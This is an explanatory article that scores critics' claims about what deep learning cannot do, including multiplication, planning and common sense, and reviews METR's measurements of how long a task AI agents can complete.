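# Claimed Limits of Deep Learning That Still Hold in 2026

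## What a limit claim says and how it can be overturned

Deep learning is a method of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use it, as do image generators, speech recognisers and a growing number of robots. Since about 2017 critics, some of them well-known practitioners of the method, have published lists of things it could not do, such as write programs, reason, plan ahead and cope with situations unlike its training examples. Deep learning systems have since done many of those things. Others on the lists remain wholly or partly undone, and a few are worded too loosely for any experiment to settle.

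A limit claim is a statement that deep learning, or a system built on it, cannot do a named thing. Similar claims about machines are older than neural networks. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Alan Turing answered her in 1950, arguing that computers could in principle emulate every aspect of human intelligence. The exchange, retold in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, has a familiar problem in that Lovelace did not specify what a machine would have to produce to count as originating something.

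### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does simple arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. Numbers called weights determine this arithmetic, and a large network has many billions of them. Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a loss function measures how far its output is from the right answer, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats these steps for each new example.

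For a language model, the examples are text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss there is $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and large when $p$ is close to 0. Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answers are already in the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes this stage, called pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

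Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Human raters can supply the scores. For mathematics and code, a program can check automatically whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. Automatic scoring works for checkable tasks, meaning those whose success a computer can test quickly. Open-ended tasks, whose goal or quality needs human judgment, are harder to score.

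A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its behaviour can still change a good deal with what users put in its input. This is called in-context learning. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, gives a small example in which a model was asked to multiply three pairs of numbers. It got two wrong, including 299 × 89, for which it gave 26,911 instead of 26,611. When its input included written instructions for the steps of long multiplication, the same model got all three right. Three problems are far too few to measure the effect, but they illustrate how the input can change a model's answers without changing its weights.

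Developers also build software, called a scaffold, around the model. The scaffold can give the model a memory, standing instructions, the chance to retry, and tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter. ChatGPT is a system that contains the model GPT-5 and many other parts. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools and seeing the results, until a task is done.

### True of the network, false of the system

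Many limit claims are true or false depending on whether they describe a model alone or a system that gives the model tools. For example, *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain, et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 on newly generated problems with and without tools. On multiplication, it scored 82.4% without tools and 98.2% with a calculator, so the claim that GPT-5 gets more than one multiplication in ten wrong was true of the model alone but false of the model with a calculator.

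A sharper dispute of the same kind concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, began to collapse at seven or eight disks when they had to list every move. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), described preliminary tests in which similar models were asked to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing the 32,767 moves directly would take about 390,000 tokens, at the 12 tokens per move that Srivastava and colleagues estimate.

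Both results can be right, because one concerns carrying out a long procedure without mistakes and the other concerns knowing the procedure and handing it to a machine that doesn't make them. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves more generally that adding a deterministic tool strictly enlarges the set of outputs a language model can produce. Whether to consider the network alone or the system that includes its tools depends on why someone asks. A claim about how networks learn has to be about networks, but a claim about what AI will do to programmers' jobs has to be about systems, since employers won't take the tools away. Critics can't use evidence about the bare network to support a conclusion about the system, and enthusiasts can't do the reverse.

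### Never, not this way, and not yet

"Deep learning cannot do X" can mean three things that need different kinds of evidence. It can mean that no neural network will ever do X, however people build or train it. It can mean that present training methods will not produce X, even with more data and bigger networks, though some new idea might. Or it can be a forecast that no system of any design will do X by a given date.

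Writers switch between these kinds of claim, often within a page. In May 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, published *The limitations of deep learning* on its blog. He described many applications as out of reach for "current deep learning techniques", which is a claim about the recipe. A few lines later he wrote that programming and long-term planning are out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", because a network is only a chain of continuous geometric transformations and most programs have no such form. That is close to an impossibility claim. As an example, he said that even millions of product descriptions, paired with the matching source code, would not let anyone train a model to read a description and generate the codebase. If a later system does that with reinforcement learning and a scaffold, a defender of the recipe claim can fairly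 reply that these were not the techniques of 2017. That reply is harder to make for the geometric argument, because a network trained with reinforcement learning is still a chain of continuous transformations.

Multiplication is a good place to see the kinds of claim come apart, because researchers have taken the failure to pieces. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, worked with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. They trained a tiny one, with two layers, on 80,800 problems of four digits by four digits, showing it only questions and answers. It got fewer than 1% of whole answers right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The errors sat in the middle digits of the product, which depend on many pairs of input digits at once. Then they trained a network of the original size on data that included the worked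 steps, and removed those steps a few at a time until none remained. It reached 100% on problems held out from training. So the recipe failed, and the failure said nothing about what a network of that size could do. (Even the claim that scale doesn't help needs a size attached to it: Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%.)

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a network with 321 weights to multiply long numbers. Wei laid the digits out on a two-dimensional grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and trained the network on single steps of the correct procedure. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error in the tests. Five other designs, including transformers,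 used the same grid and training, but their accuracy fell to 0% beyond the lengths they had trained on. Neural networks can therefore multiply long numbers, at least when the person setting them up already knows the procedure.

One working example, like Wei's, refutes an impossibility claim, but establishing one takes a proof, not just repeated failures. A recipe claim needs a date and a description of the recipe, because the recipe keeps changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Forecasts are easier to judge because they resolve on a set date, whatever the reason for the outcome. A skeptic can be right that something won't happen by a given date and still be wrong that it is impossible,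 or can be wrong about the date because of a method nobody had in mind.

### Four verdicts

Four verdicts are enough to record how a limit claim has fared.

| Verdict | When it applies | An example about multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | No known result contradicts the claim, in its original or a fairly restated form | "No transformer trained only on short numbers can, without tools, multiply numbers hundreds of times longer" |
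| Narrowed | The claim is false as first stated but true of a smaller, clearly described set of cases | "Transformers cannot learn four-digit multiplication": true of small ones that see only questions and answers |
| Overturned | A documented result contradicts the claim on its own terms | "Neural networks cannot learn to multiply long numbers" |
| Too vague to score | No possible result would clearly confirm or refute the claim | "Networks do not really understand multiplication" |

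One good experiment could overturn a verdict of "standing." The example in the table has that verdict because Wei's March 2026 review of earlier work puts the best extension beyond training length, in the main line of transformer research it covers, at two to three times.

A claim that is "too vague to score" may still be correct and reasonable. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, discusses the well-known argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing if meaning is the relation between words and things outside language. But on that definition a program can translate well without learning meaning, so the argument can't be used to predict how well any system will do on a text task. Other writers misuse it when they cite it as if it could.

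### What makes a refutation fair

The first step in testing a claim that deep learning cannot do X is to settle what counts as doing X, which system has to do it, and who judges. Otherwise, both sides will interpret the result as they like.

The test material also has to be new to the model. Srivastava and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one test problem turns up in training if training samples are random draws. With *n* test problems, *M* possible problems and *N* training samples, that chance is $1-(1-n/M)^N$, or roughly $1-e^{-nN/M}$. For ten thousand test problems, a trillion possible ones and a hundred billion training samples, the exponent is −1,000 and a leak is practically certain. Real training data are not random draws, but duplication and curation usually make a leak more likely. Training on the test problems themselves raised the score of a Qwen model with seven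 billion weights from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Training the same model on the researchers' own generated problems raised its score on fresh ones only from 36.1% to 57.4%.

A refutation needs a stated success rate too. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers test for capabilities all the time without having examined what it means to have one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a workable definition that excludes lucky guesses, in which a task is within a model's capability only if its probability of success exceeds a set threshold. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, so publishing only the success refutes only the claim that the model never succeeds. Failures need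 the same care. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a grading program that misread the answer.

Human baselines matter because people fail tests too. Bowman gives the example of adversarial test sets, which people build by writing questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong. Any model that makes errors will score zero on a set built this way against it. A careful human could score zero the same way, because annotators disagree on many language questions that have no clearly right answer. A score on such a set means little without a human score to compare it with. Bowman also discusses overstated success, citing a 2018 announcement of human parity in machine translation. He argues that it badly exaggerated what the system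 had achieved, by any ordinary idea of a human-level translator.

Finally, a refutation must disclose any help the model received. People can choose the best of many outputs, give hints, or tune a scaffold to the one task being tested. Outsiders sometimes cannot detect this help. For example, Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be calling a hidden tool. Help does not invalidate a refutation if the original claim was about systems, but readers have to know about it. Wei's grid provides a great deal of help, and Wei describes it in full.

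Reports of failure deserve the same scrutiny. Bowman proposes that they state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) follow this rule in *Close enough?*. They gave five small open models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, with no tools and room for only a very short answer, and accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. They name the models and their sizes, and note that commercial systems often use tools for large calculations. Their results support a limit claim about small networks that answer immediately, but not about AI in general.

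### Restating a claim after it fails

When a result contradicts a limit claim, the claim's author often says it meant something narrower. This can be honest, since scientists regularly restate hypotheses and a first wording is seldom the best one, but it can also be a way to avoid ever admitting that the claim was wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi dispute is a fairly clean example of an honest retreat. After models had written working programs for 15 disks, a critic could retreat to the claim that bare models cannot write out long move sequences without error. The original experiment had tested this, and there was reason to think the failure was real, because with eight disks the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit. The narrower claim also has the merit of being easy to prove wrong, since a bare model that reliably lists all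 1,023 moves for ten disks would overturn it. But it no longer supports sweeping conclusions about whether the models reason, and a critic who keeps drawing them has not really retreated.

When a limit claim is restated, it helps to ask whether the author concedes that the old wording was false, and whether someone who hasn't seen any scores could tell which new tasks the new claim covers. The restatement should also follow from the original reason for the limit. Bai and colleagues trace the failure to a training method that never picks up the links between distant digits, so it is natural to limit the claim to that method. Inserting "truly" or "genuinely" before the verb has no such justification, and neither does moving the boundary after every new model to wherever the failures now are.

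Some evasion consists of citing old evidence in the present tense, without restating the claim. Bowman follows a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who fooled reading-comprehension programs by adding distracting sentences to the text. The best program they studied scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two altered tests. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Enthusiasts similarly answer a claim about a hard task with a success on an easier task of the same name.

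## Skeptics' predictions from 2017 to 2026, scored

Three critics have made most of the limit claims specific enough to score, and none of them dismisses deep learning. François Chollet wrote one of its most popular software libraries. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook and then Meta, is one of its inventors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and probably the best-known skeptic, has held since 2012 that deep learning is one useful component among several that an intelligent machine will need. He repeats and stands by that statement in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018).

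### Software from a product description

Chollet's 2017 claim is the easiest to score because it names a task. In a post on the Keras blog, he said no model could read a product manager's description of software and write the code. Coding agents now do this every day, sometimes for very large programs, so the claim has been overturned.

Chollet argued that most programs can't take the form of a neural network, and that even getting a network to learn to sort a list was "tremendously difficult". But an agent doesn't have to sort the list itself, because it can write a sorting program as text for an ordinary computer to run. Chollet came close to this idea when he ended the post by suggesting that computer programs were a likely medium for abstract reasoning.

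He had also said that long-term planning, the scientific method and anything else that requires reasoning were out of reach for deep learning. Mathematics is a fair test of that claim. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, August 2026) lists an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry, and two cryptanalysis results from Anthropic. Schneier still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

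The 2017 post's distinction between two kinds of generalization has held up better. Chollet contrasted local generalization, or coping with inputs close to the training data, with the extreme generalization of people, who can adapt to a new situation with little or no new data. He argued that a network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. He later built the ARC puzzles to measure this difference.

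### Ten limits, nine of them "thus far"

Marcus published his own list of ten challenges in *Deep Learning* (January 2018), and nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Read literally, they describe the state of the art at the time, and they were mostly right. They count as claims about limits because Marcus concluded from them that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

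The argument behind the list goes back to 1997, when Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They learned those and handled some new even numbers, but given 15 they returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never met a case where the last digit of the answer should be 1. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and he treated many of the ten limits as symptoms of this problem.

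The sixth limit, on prior knowledge, has held up worst. Marcus listed questions that people can answer without training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that deep learning had "little to offer such problems" and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to apply it to them. He also asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and said no training set would tell us. Today's chatbots, trained on a large sample of the web, answer all of these questions. Marcus was picturing a network that learns one labelled data set at a time. To his credit, the first remedy he proposed in the same paper was learning without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a film. Language models learn in the same way by predicting the next word.

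His first limit, that deep learning is "data hungry", has narrowed. He invented the word *schmister*, for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and wrote that a person can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, but that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from verbal definitions. In-context learning is such a mechanism. The model that multiplied correctly once its input spelled out the steps was learning from a verbal explanation. However, training a model from scratch still takes vastly more text than any person reads.

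Several of the other headings contain a word that makes them hard to refute. According to these headings, deep learning has no "natural" way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside clauses, and cannot "inherently" distinguish causation from correlation. A model could parse every nested sentence and answer every causal question correctly without contradicting either claim, because a critic could still say the ability was not natural or inherent. The ninth heading, that answers "often cannot be fully trusted", is clear, but it will stay true for as long as models make mistakes with any frequency.

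### Trophies, cookies and a moving table

*GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which Marcus published in The Gradient in January 2020, tested OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus gave it the start of a sentence and let it continue. For two trophies on a table plus another, it gave a total of "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. For the language most likely spoken by a man from Delphi, which the prompt placed in Greece, it gave Greek on one try, Latin on the next and "Coptic Arabic" on the third. It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's own pilot benchmark.

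He concluded from this that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that keeping track of objects and events over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". He called the model a test of the empiricist idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, and said the idea had so far failed.

Larger models of the same kind then learned to do the sums. Scott Alexander's *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes this as a cycle in which a new model impresses people, somebody (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model does those tasks, and the objectors find slightly harder ones. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote, in an essay reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, that it could write code, reason through difficult mathematics and ace college exams, which most people a few years earlier had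 thought were "impenetrable walls". These results overturn the claim that a next-word predictor can't follow simple events, but the claim that prediction isn't understanding is too vague to score.

LeCun made a bolder claim in 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Put an object on a table, he said, and push the table: everyone knows that the object moves too, but no text explains it. A machine that learned only from text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this". Unlike Marcus's "thus far", this is an impossibility claim, so a single text-only model that gets it right is enough to refute it. ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that year and had learned from text alone, could do so. It could also explain why a larger cube has fewer places to fit in a living room, and give sensible coordinates for the sofa and the bookshelf. (Later models are worse tests, because many of them have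 also trained on images.)

The premise was mistaken. People rarely write down that objects move with tables, but they often write about trays, earthquakes and spilled drinks, and a model can infer the rule from those. When LeCun returned to the theme in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman similarly objected that language is very compressed, so it may hold more about the world than its size suggests. LeCun's broader view is that most early learning has nothing to do with language. A correct sentence about a table doesn't refute that, and robots are a better test of it.

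### Seven predictions about GPT-4

By Christmas 2022 Marcus had changed the kind of prediction he made. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, he guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow people's minds and expected it to solve many of the specific items that earlier models had failed. He also made seven "dark predictions". GPT-4 would still make stupid errors that were hard to foresee. Its reasoning would be unreliable and its medical advice untrustworthy. It would often hallucinate (present false statements as fact). Programmers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other software. It would not be AGI. Alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, would remain unsolved. Language models would turn out to be only part of the eventual solution, as historians would agree in 2043.

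The predictions about errors, hallucination, AGI and alignment were right about GPT-4. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The second prediction was also right about GPT-4 but now holds in a smaller area. In 2025 models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis acknowledged as a remarkable feat. Quanta Magazine (2026) discusses those medals alongside work at the Santa Fe Institute suggesting that models can do very well on careful benchmarks for the wrong reasons. That is a reason to doubt how far the ability extends, though it would not make a model's proof of an open conjecture any less correct.

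The prediction about connecting a model to other software is the most concrete of the seven, and it has failed, because every agent depends on such a connection. Marcus reissued the list for the next model, with a few lines trimmed, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, and said he had been "right on the money" the first time. But GPT-5 multiplies more accurately with a calculator, which it uses by writing output for another program to read.

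The last prediction can't be settled before 2043, but part of it is holding up reasonably well. Marcus had argued earlier in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and that making models bigger would not be enough. In Fortune (2025) he recalled that Sam Altman, LeCun and many others had ridiculed him for this, and he compared the scaling laws to Moore's law, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. Recent gains do owe less to size and more to post-training than earlier ones did, so he was right that size alone would not be enough. But reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same networks, so progress moved to another part of deep learning and did not hit a wall.

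### Sixteen out of seventeen

At the start of 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later he counted 16 of those 17 (94%) as correct, so by his own scoring he was not overconfident. That score would show unusual foresight only if many other people had disagreed with his predictions.

Only seven of Gary Marcus's seventeen predictions for 2025 concern what AI can do. The others deal mostly with profits, regulation, electricity, product launches and jobs. Some of these were safe predictions, such as that copyright lawsuits "will continue throughout the year" and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. The seven about abilities were that AGI would not arrive, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors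 would each "continue to haunt" generative AI, that agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that humanoid robots would disappoint. He deserves credit for the first, because Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. The task prediction set a specific number and could have been wrong. The three "continue to haunt" predictions set no threshold, so even one bad answer a year would satisfy them.

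Critics mostly objected to the suggestion, made alongside the score, that the field had stalled. Marcus called GPT-5 "underwhelming". The critics agreed that it was only an incremental improvement on OpenAI's previous model, but pointed out that it was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4 and in line with the earlier trend. Marcus has marked down some of his older predictions. He wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors" and that his forecast that 2024 would be a year of disillusionment with AI was overstated.

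For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not come that year or the next, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that research on alternatives to pure language models would grow. He also predicted that 2025 would look like the peak of a bubble and that AI would become an election issue. Valuations kept rising in 2026, which he had said might happen before they fell. He expected to score worse than in 2025 because researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made real progress more likely.

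That expectation comes closer to revising his views than his public statements of autumn 2026, which are about danger. On September 9, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott because he said the leading labs were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent, though he added that he does not worry much about extinction. Three weeks later, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued for outside regulation. In October, Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported Marcus's warning that AI will cost lives. None of this contradicts his older claims, since a system can be both unreliable and dangerous, and he had called GPT-4 "reckless and hard to control" before OpenAI released it. He has also kept his position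 on reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus defends the Tower of Hanoi experiments and the case for combining neural networks with classical, rule-based programs.

### The verdicts

| Date | Claim | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Chollet: no model can turn a product description into a codebase | Overturned | Coding agents do it |
| Jan 2018 | Marcus, limit 1: data hungry, cannot learn from a definition | Narrowed | Definitions in the input work; training still needs huge amounts of text |
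| | 2: shallow, transfers poorly | Narrowed | Newer models recovered much of the accuracy that distracting sentences had cost |
| | 3: no natural way to handle hierarchy | Too vague to score | "Natural" names no test |
| | 4: struggles with open-ended inference | Narrowed | GPT-4 passed exams that require it; inference about unfamiliar material is less certain |
| | 5: not sufficiently transparent | Standing | Developers cannot reliably read a large model's reasons off its weights |
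| | 6: not integrated with prior knowledge | Overturned | Chatbots answer the common-sense examples |
| | 7: cannot inherently tell cause from correlation | Too vague to score | "Inherently" names no test |
| | 8: presumes a stable world | Narrowed | Weights go out of date, but search tools supply new facts |
| | 9: answers often cannot be fully trusted | Standing | Hallucinations persist |
| | 10: difficult to engineer with | Too vague to score | "Difficult" has no threshold |
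| Jan 2020 | Marcus: a next-word predictor cannot follow simple events | Overturned | Larger models of the same kind |
| 2022 | LeCun: text can never teach that objects move with a table | Overturned | ChatGPT, text only |
| 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Narrowed | Size alone now gives less; post-training kept progress going |
| Dec 2022 | Marcus on GPT-4, 1 and 3: odd errors, hallucinations | Standing | Both persist in later models |
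| | 2: unreliable reasoning | Narrowed | Olympiad gold medals and proofs of open problems |
| | 4: cannot reliably drive other software | Overturned | Agents and tool use |
| | 5: GPT-4 will not be AGI | Standing | It was not |
| | 6: alignment unsolved | Standing | The labs say so themselves |
| | 7: language models only part of the solution | Too vague to score | Marcus names no system that would count against it |
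| Jan 2025 | Marcus: at most four of the ten bet tasks solved in 2025 | Standing | He counted no more than four, perhaps none |
| | No AGI in 2025 | Standing | The year ended without it |
| Around Jan 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Standing | Open until the end of 2027 |

### Harder, or only vaguer

Nearly all the claims that failed were about specific tasks, while those that survived are about reliability, trust and the arrival of general intelligence. This is partly because a single success refutes "No model can write a codebase from a description", while a single false answer confirms "Models will still hallucinate". If a developer cut the rate of false answers from one in five to one in five hundred, the second prediction would still be true, although most users would say that the problem had changed completely.

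Some of these predictions still hold only because of their wording. A claim about reliability can be tested if it states a rate or a comparison with people, and Marcus has made such a comparison. When Hoffmann asked him about benchmarks in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he described a challenge he first proposed in 2014, in which a machine watches a new film that is not in its training data and explains why the characters acted as they did and which lines are funny. He said language models might get this right some of the time, but "nowhere near as reliably as the average person". Researchers could check that by comparing models with volunteers on a few unreleased films.

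Developers can fix a named failure by training on similar cases, which is one reason Marcus's published examples kept going out of date. But they can't train on every way a user might phrase a question or every odd situation an agent might meet. Forecasts about AGI combine this difficulty with a loose definition. General ability is plainly harder than any single task, but Marcus put firm dates on it, even though he has complained that other people weaken the definition.

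Marcus's answer is that his failed examples were only illustrations of an underlying problem. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he agreed that each new model was more likely to get any given question right, but said he saw no reason to think the problem had gone away. He told Hoffmann that he had been describing it since 1998: networks do well near their training data and break down far from it. The record supports much of this. His 2018 list includes the warning about trust, and in 2020 he complained that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next.

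But he also claimed that deep learning lacked certain abilities. He said it had little to offer on common sense and that following events lay outside GPT-2's scope, yet the next generations of the same technology had both abilities. He thinks these systems fail because they lack explicit models of the world, and that they will need new architectures to get them. The remaining errors fit that theory, but they fit Alexander's view equally well. He held that the models were too small and that the errors would keep shrinking with scale, as they have so far.

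## Long tasks whose results can be checked

Agents now finish, on their own, software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, largely because they repair mistakes that tests reveal. For tasks whose results can be checked, this overturns the claim that AI cannot sustain long work. Chollet made an early version of that claim in 2017, when he remarked that long-term planning was out of reach. The claim is easy to believe because unreliability does the most harm in long work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

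### Timing people to grade machines

Most of the measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, which grades a task by how long it takes a person, not the AI. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR began with 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. One of the longer ones, rated at eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

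METR then paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, for timed attempts at the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes. Next, an agent attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and METR scored each run as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

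$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. Both $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each agent. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

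OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, and a factor of five would put o3's at 22 minutes. Since $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ when $x = \ln 4$, $\beta$ would be $\ln 4/\ln 5$, or about 0.86. On this curve, o3 would have an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 34% for a four-hour task and 22% for an eight-hour one. Its 95% horizon would be under four minutes, though METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure it with any confidence.

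A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks near its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows this for GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

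### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between GPT-2 and o3, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 was 89 days. The models hadn't changed, so the new choice of tasks alone made recent progress look faster.

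These are METR's estimates on the enlarged suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

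The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought that was much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. She reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks rated above eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks in a suite, few tasks remain to measure how much further it could go.

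Another weakness was that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering the months to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded by building longer tasks. It published new results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended.

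The claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week comes from the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The claim fits the earlier numbers, since a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 40 hours in August at that rate. But 40 hours also lies inside the interval METR had already given Opus 4.6, so "a week" is better read as a rough estimate than as a measurement. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the horizon for fairly dependable work would be 7 to 10 hours, or about one working day.

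### How much the hours can bear

Some critics question METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in human time is the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a rising curve, shared by all the models, and fitted its shape to the data. In a second version, they also let each task be harder or easier than its human time would suggest. On tasks held back from the fitting, the new curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method.

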